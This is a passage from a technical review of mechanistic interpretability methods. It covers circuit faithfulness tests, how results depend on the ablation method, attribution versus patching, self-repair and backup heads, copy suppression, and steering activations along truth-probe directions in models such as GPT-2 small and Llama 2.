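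*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K). This test can detect when a circuit omits a redundant mechanism. If a model has two parallel mechanisms and either one is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but removing that mechanism from both makes the circuit fail while the model still works.

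The differences were small when the researchers removed random subsets or all the heads of one type. They then searched for the worst subset by adding heads one at a time, and found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original gap. The circuit therefore fails the strictest version of the test. The subsets that exposed the failure mixed heads of several types and had no obvious interpretation.

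*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to matter. Since a head may matter only when others are missing, it passes if removing it has an effect after some other set of heads has been removed. Removing any head in the circuit this way could change the gap by at least 1% of its original size, which is a low bar.

A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. It had half as many heads as the 26-head circuit, with no backup or negative ones, but its gap was within 0.1 of the full model's. Judged by faithfulness alone, it would have been the better explanation. Removing random subsets or whole types of head showed that it was less complete than the 26-head circuit, although the search for the worst subset found similarly large differences for both.

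Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

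### The same circuit under other ablations

The 87% figure depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues re-tested the circuit with methods that had seemed reasonable in earlier work, and the results ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A result below 0% means the circuit rates the wrong name as more likely than the right one, and a result above 100% means it favors the right name by a wider margin than the full model does.

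Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. Ablating connections only at the token positions named in the circuit, which best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, as did ablating heads at every token position.

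The score also depended on whether the gaps were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has gaps of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has gaps of 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the full model's gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average was partly the result of very high and very low scores cancelling out.

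Part of this variation arises because the ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights encode a known program. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information and breaks the program, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection appears unnecessary.

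An earlier study had used zero ablation to define the correct circuit for this model but resample ablation to search for it, and its three search algorithms seemed to miss some connections. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both, all three algorithms found the correct circuit perfectly. Whether a head is necessary depends on what replaces it. For example, a circuit for the name task should include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all if the test uses zero ablation, but not if it uses mean ablation.

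### Whether attribution predicts the effect of patching

Direct logit attribution takes much less compute than patching, so it would be useful if the two ranked components similarly. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared them in two reward models, which score responses during the training of chat models. A reward model produces a single score, so its equivalent of direct logit attribution projects each component's output onto one vector instead of the unembedding matrix. The 64 components in each model were whole attention and MLP blocks, not individual heads.

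Components with larger attributions did not tend to have larger patching effects. The Spearman rank correlation between the sizes of the two averaged −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In Skywork-Reward, the last three MLP blocks dominated attribution, while early or middle components had the largest patching effects. On a pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, the last MLP block contributed 5.60 to the reward and the other two contributed 1.90 and 0.91. All three had patching effects near zero, while patching the first MLP block changed the reward by 30.31.

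Nadaf's explanation is that other pathways can make up for a missing late block but not a missing early one. This can't explain the result for the last MLP block, since no block follows it. Part of the explanation may be that a block that adds about the same amount to both responses' scores would have a high attribution but a small patching effect. The effect of 30.31 is also hard to interpret because it is nearly five times the average reward difference between the better and worse responses in that category. The patch may have disrupted the model instead of just transferring the other response's score. Each correlation comes from only three pairs of responses, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. These pairs are enough to show that attribution can fail badly as a guide to patching effects, but not how often it does.

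Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, made a larger comparison in Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 heads. The model read hospital discharge summaries and wrote diagnosis codes such as N18.9 one token at a time. The first letter of a code selects a broad clinical area, called a chapter, and later characters narrow it down. Saha Roy mean-ablated every head separately at ten points in one summary where the model chose a chapter. The correlations between direct logit attribution and the measured effects were close to zero, ranging from −0.11 to 0.07.

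Across 1,959 choices between similar codes, such as N18.9 after the model had already mentioned N18.1, the median Spearman correlation with exact ablation was 0.40 for direct logit attribution and 0.69 for the first-order estimate that attribution patching uses. These figures cover only the heads selected for exact testing. Direct logit attribution ranked some final-layer heads correctly but missed heads that act through later heads. Removing one layer 30 head, which attends to the earlier, similar code, had an effect of 0.27, but direct logit attribution gave that head only 0.05.

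A programming error in the first version of Saha Roy's code helped separate direct from indirect effects. The error stopped gradients from passing through later attention layers, so attribution patching missed every effect that runs through another head. On the ten chapter choices, the estimated effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.36 with the exact effects. Fixing the error raised the correlation to 0.84, and the top 20 heads by estimated effect accounted for 92% of the effect of the true top 20.

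Attribution patching can come even closer to activation patching. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between the two methods in Llama-3.1-70B on a pattern-completion task, and 95% of the top 20 heads were the same. The gradient estimate therefore seems good enough to choose candidates for exact tests, while direct logit attribution will miss important heads that act through other heads.

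Choosing heads by ablation alone can also mislead, because some heads matter whatever the model is deciding. To correct for this, Saha Roy measured each head's importance at places in the text where the model was not choosing a code, and subtracted it from the head's importance where the model was choosing one. Removing the top eight heads for chapter choices reduced the model's preference for its chosen letter by 62%. Copying their outputs into a different patient's summary, where the model had chosen another letter, restored 67% of that preference. Random sets of eight heads had neither effect.

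Removing the 40 lowest-ranked heads eliminated 89% of the preference, about as much as removing a good set of heads, but copying them into the other summary moved the model further from the original choice. Saha Roy attributes the damage to heads with large general effects. Someone who saw only the ablation could easily have concluded that this set carries the choice of chapter.

Li and colleagues combine direct logit attribution with removal and replacement. In Pythia-410M, they used attribution only to narrow the 384 heads to 192 candidates, then tested these individually and searched for small groups that did well on both removal and replacement. They selected heads using artificial prompts with different numbers of the letters B and C, and measured how the counts shifted the model's preference between two answers. Removing groups of 1 to 12 heads eliminated 65.5% to 91.6% of this shift.

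The selected heads also mattered when the prompts were in ordinary language. Li and colleagues gave the model sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Removing eight heads chosen using only the artificial prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8.

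### Comparing methods on a common benchmark

Results from different studies are hard to compare when each uses its own task and ablation. Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) therefore standardizes both. It covers the name task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt comes with fixed alternative versions that supply the replacement activations.

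The benchmark scores a circuit by

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Recovering nothing gives 0, and matching the full model gives 1. So that no one has to choose a single cut-off, each method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them.

Mueller and colleagues then summarise the scores in two ways, because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different aims. The first measure is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, which rewards finding components that help with the task. The second is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, which rewards matching the full model, including the components that make it do worse. For example, leaving out GPT-2's negative name movers could push f above 1, which would improve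 the score on the first measure but worsen it on the second.

The methods that performed best at finding circuits were attribution methods, such as attribution patching, and methods that learn which components they can switch off. This ranking holds for the benchmark's own kind of replacement, and Miller and colleagues' results suggest that another ablation could change it. Mueller and colleagues avoid this dependence in one test by using a model trained to do the name task through a known circuit, which lets them score a method directly on whether it finds the right connections. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a follow-up competition, reports particularly good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose measured contributions were unstable.

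Another part of the benchmark tests methods that locate a concept inside an activation. A supervised method that searches for directions whose replacement changes the output as predicted did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels to split activations into many directions, did no better than the activation's individual coordinates.

### Which heads carry in-context learning

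Removing heads can also show which of two proposed mechanisms matters more, provided the two groups of heads don't overlap. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads. When removing one kind, they left in place any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other. With this overlap excluded, function-vector heads mattered more for tasks with worked examples.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore attribute much of the earlier evidence for induction heads to a few induction heads that also act as function-vector heads. Their conclusion held whether they replaced head outputs with averages, zeros or the outputs of other heads. However, they chose induction heads by attention patterns alone, whereas they chose function-vector heads by a causal test on tasks similar to, but separate from, those used to measure accuracy. This makes it less surprising that removing function-vector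 heads reduced accuracy more.

A sufficiency test gives more direct evidence that function-vector heads matter. Yin and Steinhardt gave the models examples with shuffled answers, which don't show what the task is. They then added up these heads' average outputs on unshuffled examples and inserted the sum a third of the way through the network. In most of the models, this restored most of the lost accuracy.

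Induction heads may still be important during training. In the Pythia models, they appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appear after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction helps models develop the more general function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

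### Heads that resemble human brain activity

Pinier and colleagues asked whether the heads that most resemble human brain activity are also the ones a model depends on. People and models completed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. For each head, the researchers measured how much its output differed between eight kinds of pattern, and compared these differences with those in people's EEG recordings. They then used patching to estimate how much each head contributed to the right answer.

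Across 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the average rank correlation between a head's patching effect and its resemblance to brain activity was 0.017. Zero-ablating the heads with the largest patching effects lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. For the most human-like heads, this difference peaked at 12.8 points, after about twice as many heads had been removed. The human-like heads therefore contribute to accuracy, but resemblance to brain activity is a poor way to find the heads that matter most.

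Some of these heads attend mainly to the one symbol that occurs only once, which is where people also tend to look. Removing the clearest examples of these heads did less damage than removing random heads. Others attend to repeated symbols, and many of these lie in the same layers as heads that represent the abstract pattern. Removing 130 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the later heads' outputs with 100% accuracy.

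## Compensation and cancellation between components

Removing an important attention head can change a model's output less than its direct contribution suggests, because later components respond to the removal. In the four-head example, the heads contributed 3.0, 2.5, −1.5 and 0 to the gap between "Anna" and "Ben", or 4.0 in total. Suppose the third head works against "Anna" only because the first head has raised its logit. Deleting the first head then also moves the third head's contribution to zero:

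0 + 2.5 + 0 + 0 = 2.5

The gap falls by 1.5 instead of 3. Ablation alone would make the first head seem less important than the second, whose removal lowers the gap by the full 2.5.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution, which here is −1.5 − (−3.0) = 1.5. A negative value for a helpful head means that removing it also reduced later components' contribution to the logit.

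### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect-object task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured its strength there in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name mover heads reduced the gap between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

Gong and colleagues tested whether this rise kept the gap up by removing the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their original outputs. The gap fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads do compensate for part of the loss. But that is only about half of the 1.11 that these heads had gained, so other components probably adjusted in turn.

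Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

McGrath et al. (2023) used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated a whole attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They expected this to lower the top token's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since later layers would also lose information. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. In one example, layer 20 contributed much more after they ablated attention layer 18.

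When a middle layer was ablated, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variation in how much later components compensated. Nearly all of the compensation for that layer came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token. Like the third head in the example, they lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised it was ablated.

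### How much comes from normalisation

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, using ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Self-repair even occurred for heads with no attention or MLP block after them. The cause was the final normalisation, because removing a head usually shrinks the divisor and so enlarges every remaining contribution. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and d is the change in the head's direct contribution, then

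change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × d

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it shrinks the divisor enough to make S/S′ 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 rather than −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets nearly 40% of the head's contribution.

On the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, normalisation made up for about 30% of the contribution, on average, in many layers. This figure is only a rough guide, because Rushing and Nanda capped each token's share between 0 and 100% to stop extreme values from making the averages meaningless. They also describe normalisation as explaining up to 30% of the *self-repair*, which is a different quantity. If later changes restored 60% of a head's contribution, and normalisation restored 30% of the contribution, then normalisation would account for half of the self-repair.

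They give no comparable total for attention heads and MLP blocks, but they examined single neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP block. When they removed one late head from Llama 7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. Many such neurons had been lowering the right token's logit and lowered it less after the head was removed. However, picking the most helpful neuron afterwards exaggerates its importance, since changes in other neurons may cancel its effect. The neurons involved also differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

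### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain why some heads lower the logit of a likely token. They studied L10H7, one of the two negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", the model works as follows:

1. Earlier components raise the logit for "love", which has already appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
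3. It lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. They kept only the head's negative effect on the logits of tokens it attended to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. The KL divergence from the model's original output was 76.9% smaller than when they mean-ablated the head's whole direct effect, so copy suppression accounts for most of that effect on ordinary text.

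Copy suppression produces self-repair because a head has nothing to suppress once the components that raised the logit are gone. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation by later heads. Backup heads responded differently:

| Type of head | Response when name movers raise a name | Effect of attending to the name |
|---|---|---|
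| Negative | Attends more to it | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Attends less to it | Raises its logit |

Without the name movers, the negative heads suppress the right name less and the backup heads copy it more. Both changes widen the gap again.

The backup heads seem to respond to more than the predicted name. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name's unembedding direction from the signal that the name movers send to later heads, the behavior of most backup heads changed little. The signal that controls them therefore lies largely in directions that do not affect the name's logit, so a logit lens would not show it as that name.

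### Compensation that is already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a "backup" component is already responding in the ordinary run, although the name suggests that it switches on only when another component fails. In the four-head example, the third head might contribute −1.5 when the first head is at full strength, −0.75 at half strength and 0 when the first head is removed. If the third head worked like a switch, its contribution would stay constant until the first head's signal fell below some threshold.

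Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the values of these neurons in steps, from their values on one statement to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured the contributions of 81 later units, such as neurons.

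As the signal weakened, the contributions of 68 units changed reliably along a straight line, rising in 52 units, which the paper calls counterweights, and falling in the other 16. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the settings in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, which supports a gradual response over a sudden switch. The researchers had selected units that promote or suppress words related to truth, so counterweights may be less common among other units. The study also covers only one task.

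Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This does not necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda, who measured a different quantity. Also, removing a head shortens the final vector, whereas replacing a neuron's value with another ordinary value does not necessarily do so.

The same study shows why zero ablation may not be a neutral way to remove information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, so the neutral value is the midpoint, 4. Setting the activation to zero puts it four times as far from the midpoint as a false statement does, so later components receive an exaggerated signal for "false". Their response is then weak evidence of how they would react if the information were merely missing.

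### When a later head erases an earlier one

Cancellation can also make a head look more important than it is. Suppose one head adds 2 to a logit and a later head reads that output and subtracts 2. Direct logit attribution gives the first head a score of +2 and the second a score of −2, although together they leave the logit unchanged.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real case in a four-layer model. To track how much of a head's output b remains in a later vector a, they used the projection ratio

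(a · b) / |b|²

A ratio of 1 means that all of the output remains along its original direction, and 0 means that none does. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output. When the researchers kept the first head's output out of the values these six heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were reading the output and cancelling it.

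In random samples of text, the erasing heads' attributions offset about 61% of the first head's apparent effect on the gap between the top two tokens. Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts whose likely next token happened to align with the first head's output, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". Attribution suggested that the head favoured "bottom" over "top". But the head's attribution score hardly changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text. Four other heads with high scores lost most of their apparent effect in the same test.

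The head was therefore not computing "bottom" from the sentence about the cupboard. Its output may still be useful to the model, since other components can read it before it is erased.

### What cancellation means for reading a layer

In the four-layer model, the first head's output is still in the residual stream at the end of the second layer. A logit lens applied there would count that output towards "bottom", even though the next layer removes most of it. A tuned lens could learn to discount information that later layers regularly remove.

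McGrath and colleagues give a similar warning about decoding a single layer's output. If a later MLP block partly undoes that output, the output's direct effect on the logits differs from its full effect.

Such reversals are common in several newer model families. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the cosine similarity between these additions averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4. If two layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2 and Phi.

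Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's output up and down to check that the second layer was responding to it. Doubling the output made the second layer oppose it more strongly, and removing it often made the second layer write partly in the direction of the missing output, as in self-repair.

The next layer tended to almost completely cancel some of the directions in which the first layer wrote most, and to strengthen others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers produce several candidate meanings and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this directly. Whatever the reason for the cancellation, the next layer may remove a word that a lens shows at only one layer.

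### Remedies and their limits

Self-repair is usually incomplete, and a few heads tend to matter far more than the rest. Rushing and Nanda therefore expect ablation to find most of the important heads in a circuit, though it may misclassify borderline ones, where other tests can help.

Kadem and Zheng point out that removing redundant heads together can show that they matter even when removing each one alone does not. But there are many possible groups to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and larger models have far more.

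Gong and colleagues narrow the search for backup heads by removing a known set of heads and checking which others then become more important. In the indirect-object task, this separated the documented backup heads from the others with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage gave only 0.40, so damage to the model alone does not explain the result.

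The method requires researchers to already know the main heads, and the evidence for it is weaker beyond this circuit. Across 12 further tests, its ranking had an average agreement of only 0.12 with the repair each head carried out. In eight other models, the induction heads it selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the next-strongest induction heads in only five of them.

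If the third head in the example is frozen at −1.5, deleting the first makes the gap fall by the full 3.0. But freezing all later components also hides the effect of any useful information that a head passes to them, so the fourth head, which supplies information to the first, would appear to do nothing. Freezing only the final divisor would remove the scale effect and leave the other responses in place. When Gong and colleagues froze the divisors throughout the model, the AUROC for finding backup heads rose to 0.983. Either kind of freezing creates a combination of activations that may never occur in an ordinary run.

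**Comparing direct and total effects.** The four heads would give these results:

| Head | Direct contribution to the gap | Fall in the gap after removal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Second | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Third | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1.5 |

The first row is evidence of compensation, and the fourth is evidence of an indirect contribution. Removing the fourth head causes a drop of 1.5 because it disables the first head, and without the first head, the third no longer suppresses "Anna".

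Both effects can be present even when the figures are equal. If the first head also supplied information that raised the gap by 1.5 through another head, deleting it would lower the gap by 3.0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 3.0. Because this equals the head's direct contribution, the comparison would reveal neither the compensation nor the indirect contribution. Patching individual paths could separate them, but only if researchers test the right paths.

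## Changing activations along truth directions

Researchers test whether a model uses a probe's truth direction by changing activations along it during a run. They can erase the direction from the activations, or push a false statement's activation towards the true side and check whether the model then treats the statement as true.

### What erasure removes and what it leaves

Erasing a direction d of length 1 means subtracting an activation's component along it:

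h_new = h − (h · d) d

Elazar and colleagues repeated this deletion on BERT until linear classifiers did no better than guessing. The number of repetitions needed depends on which direction is deleted. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) draws on a theorem by Belrose and others, which shows that if two classes have the same average activation, a linear probe trained in the usual way cannot learn to tell them apart. Deleting the difference-of-means direction makes the averages equal in one step, while deleting a logistic regression direction usually leaves them different.

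In the earlier example, the true statements are at (1, 6) and (1, −2) and the false ones at (−1, 2) and (−1, −6), where the first number marks truth and the second marks fame. Logistic regression relies on the first number. Deleting it leaves fame values of 6 and −2 for the true statements and 2 and −6 for the false ones, so a threshold of 4 still classifies three of the four correctly. The difference of means points along (1, 2). Deleting that direction puts one true and one false statement at (−1.6, 0.8) and the other two at (1.6, −0.8), so no classifier can tell true from false. But it also shrinks the range of fame, which ran from −6 to 6 and now runs from −0.8 to 0.8. If the model's answers got worse after this deletion, the lost information about fame might be the reason.

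Elazar and colleagues controlled for this kind of side effect. After erasing a property, they appended its correct value to each vector and retrained the word-prediction step. Accuracy returned to 97% for part of speech, so the loss of that property can account for the damage. But it reached only 74% for the grammatical relations between words, so that erasure must have removed other things too. It had deleted 738 of each vector's 768 dimensions, and deleting the same number of random dimensions did almost as much harm.

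Erasure can also miss information that a model uses. It removes only what a linear classifier can find, but later layers are nonlinear and can use what remains. They can also rebuild the erased information, for example from other words in the sentence. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech after one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The effect of erasure also depends on the layer. When the word to be predicted was hidden, erasing part of speech harmed predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. Probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, so their accuracy would not have shown that layer 3 mattered.

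Removing truth directions can also leave information about truth in the activations. Bürger and colleagues removed both truth directions they had found and could still separate true from false statements about cities. If a model's answers stayed the same after this removal, the model might still be using the information that remained.

### Where Llama 2 forms its verdict

Marks and Tegmark wanted to push activations rather than erase them, and first had to find where in the model to do it. They used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple statements from templates about which countries cities are in, what Spanish words mean, and which of two numbers is larger. In other sets, they negated these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or". Each country appeared about as often in the false statements about cities as in the true ones, so ending in "China"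 gave no clue to whether a statement was true.

They also made a set of passages that state no facts, to separate truth from probability. Half end with the token that an earlier Llama model ranked most likely, and half with the one it ranked 100th. Negated statements also help separate the two. For the statements about Spanish words, truth and the log probability that Llama 2 70B gave the text had a correlation of 0.95, but for the negated versions it was −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false.

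Marks and Tegmark tested which residual stream vectors affect the model's answer about whether a statement is true. Their prompt had two labelled statements followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the model with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They then patched vectors from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

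In the 13B model, copying vectors had an effect in three places. The first was the city's name, where the vectors probably identify the city. The second was the end of the prompt, where a logit lens already showed words like "true". The third, between these two, was the last word of the statement and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark proposed that the model stores its judgment of whether the statement is true there. Copying a whole vector can't establish this, because the vector may also encode that the city is Toronto. They therefore trained probes on the full stop at layer 15 and used the probes' directions for a narrower intervention.

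### Pushing false statements towards true

Marks and Tegmark trained the probes using logistic regression, difference of means and contrast-consistent search. They scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gave the same probe score as the average activation for true statements. They then added the scaled direction to the activations at the last word and full stop of false statements about Spanish words, and subtracted it for true ones. None of the probes had been trained on statements about Spanish words.

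If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the size of the effect on false statements is

(D_pushed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones. A push that moves false statements to 0.3 has an effect of 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. At 1, the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does real ones. Each cell below gives the effect for logistic regression, then for the difference of means:

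| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
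| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

The truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model, changing activations along the difference-of-means direction shifted the verdict far more than changing them along the directions from logistic regression or contrast-consistent search. In the 70B model the gap was much smaller, and logistic regression twice had the larger effect.

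Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that the best direction for classifying may differ from the one along which truth changes the activations. Suppose truth moves the state along (1, 1), while fame varies independently along (0, 1). Logistic regression gives the second number no weight because fame makes it unreliable, so its push is (2, 0). The difference of means is (2, 2), the whole change that truth makes.

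The scaling also ensures that the difference of means always equals the logistic push plus a remainder perpendicular to it, so the extra effect comes from the remainder. The experiment doesn't show what the remainder contains. It may be the rest of the truth signal, as in this example, or something that merely coincides with truth, like fame in the previous example.

The last row of the table makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, shifted the 13B model's true/false outputs by 0.70 and 0.54. Those effects are larger than the ones from the direction learned on both kinds of number comparison, although the probe trained on likely text did worse than guessing on some datasets. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the direction worked because true statements about Spanish words are also the probable ones. Steering the negated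 statements would have separated truth from probability. Probability can't be the whole explanation in the 70B model, where a direction learned the same way had an effect of only 0.27 when used to shift the output on true statements toward "false", compared with at least 0.89 for the truth directions.

### Why a larger effect is not stronger evidence

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* why the direction with the largest effect is not necessarily the one the model uses. In some published experiments, patching one direction changed the output more than patching the entire state that contains it. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If patching the whole state raises a logit gap by 2 and patching one direction raises it by 6, the other directions must lower it by about 4. In an ordinary run, all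 these parts change together, so the gap rises by 2.

Tanyel and Ayvaz's main example is distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired answer. The usual objective rewards ever larger effects, and one direction trained with it in the last state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models.

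Logistic regression and the difference of means don't use the model's output during training, so they don't select directions for their large effect on it. Marks and Tegmark also compared the effects with the real gap between true and false statements, and few exceeded it. One of their results is still suspect. In the 70B model, patching showed a summary of the statement at the full stop for cities but not for Spanish words. Yet shifting activations around the full stop changed the model's true-or-false judgments on Spanish words almost completely. The comparison is loose because patching replaced one vector at a time, while the shifts changed several.

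Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how patching a direction can change the output even when the model does not otherwise use that direction. For example, a state might hold two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 for both kinds of statement. Patching the direction (1, 1) from a true statement, at (1, 0), into a false one, at (−1, 0), raises the false statement's sum from −1 to 1. Each number rises by 1, so the state becomes (0, 1), and the output changes because later layers read the second number. Copying the whole state would have left the second number at 0 and the output unchanged.

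Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small's name task. Distributed alignment search picked out a direction in an MLP block that seemed to encode a name's position, although the block contributes almost nothing to the task. MLP blocks are especially prone to this because their hidden layers contain many directions that don't affect the block's output. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer, and found a direction there whose role further experiments confirmed. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and others dispute whether the GPT-2 case involves an unused pathway.

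The difference of means avoids this problem on its own training data, because an activation value with the same average for true and false statements contributes nothing to it. Its weakness is that it includes every value whose average differs, whatever the reason.

### Requiring several tests at once

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a truth probe should pass tests of accuracy, transfer and causal effect together. They also want the probe to abstain when a model has no basis for judging a statement true or false. They tested this with statements containing invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they label neither true nor false.

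The study covers 16 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Probes with only two classes could abstain through conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to estimate the range of scores typical of each class. A statement counts as "neither" if its score falls in both ranges or outside both. This didn't help the difference-of-means probe much. In Llama 3 8B, the probe confidently classified most statements about invented cities as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, sAwMIL, learns which tokens in a statement carry the signal and has separate directions for true, false and neither.

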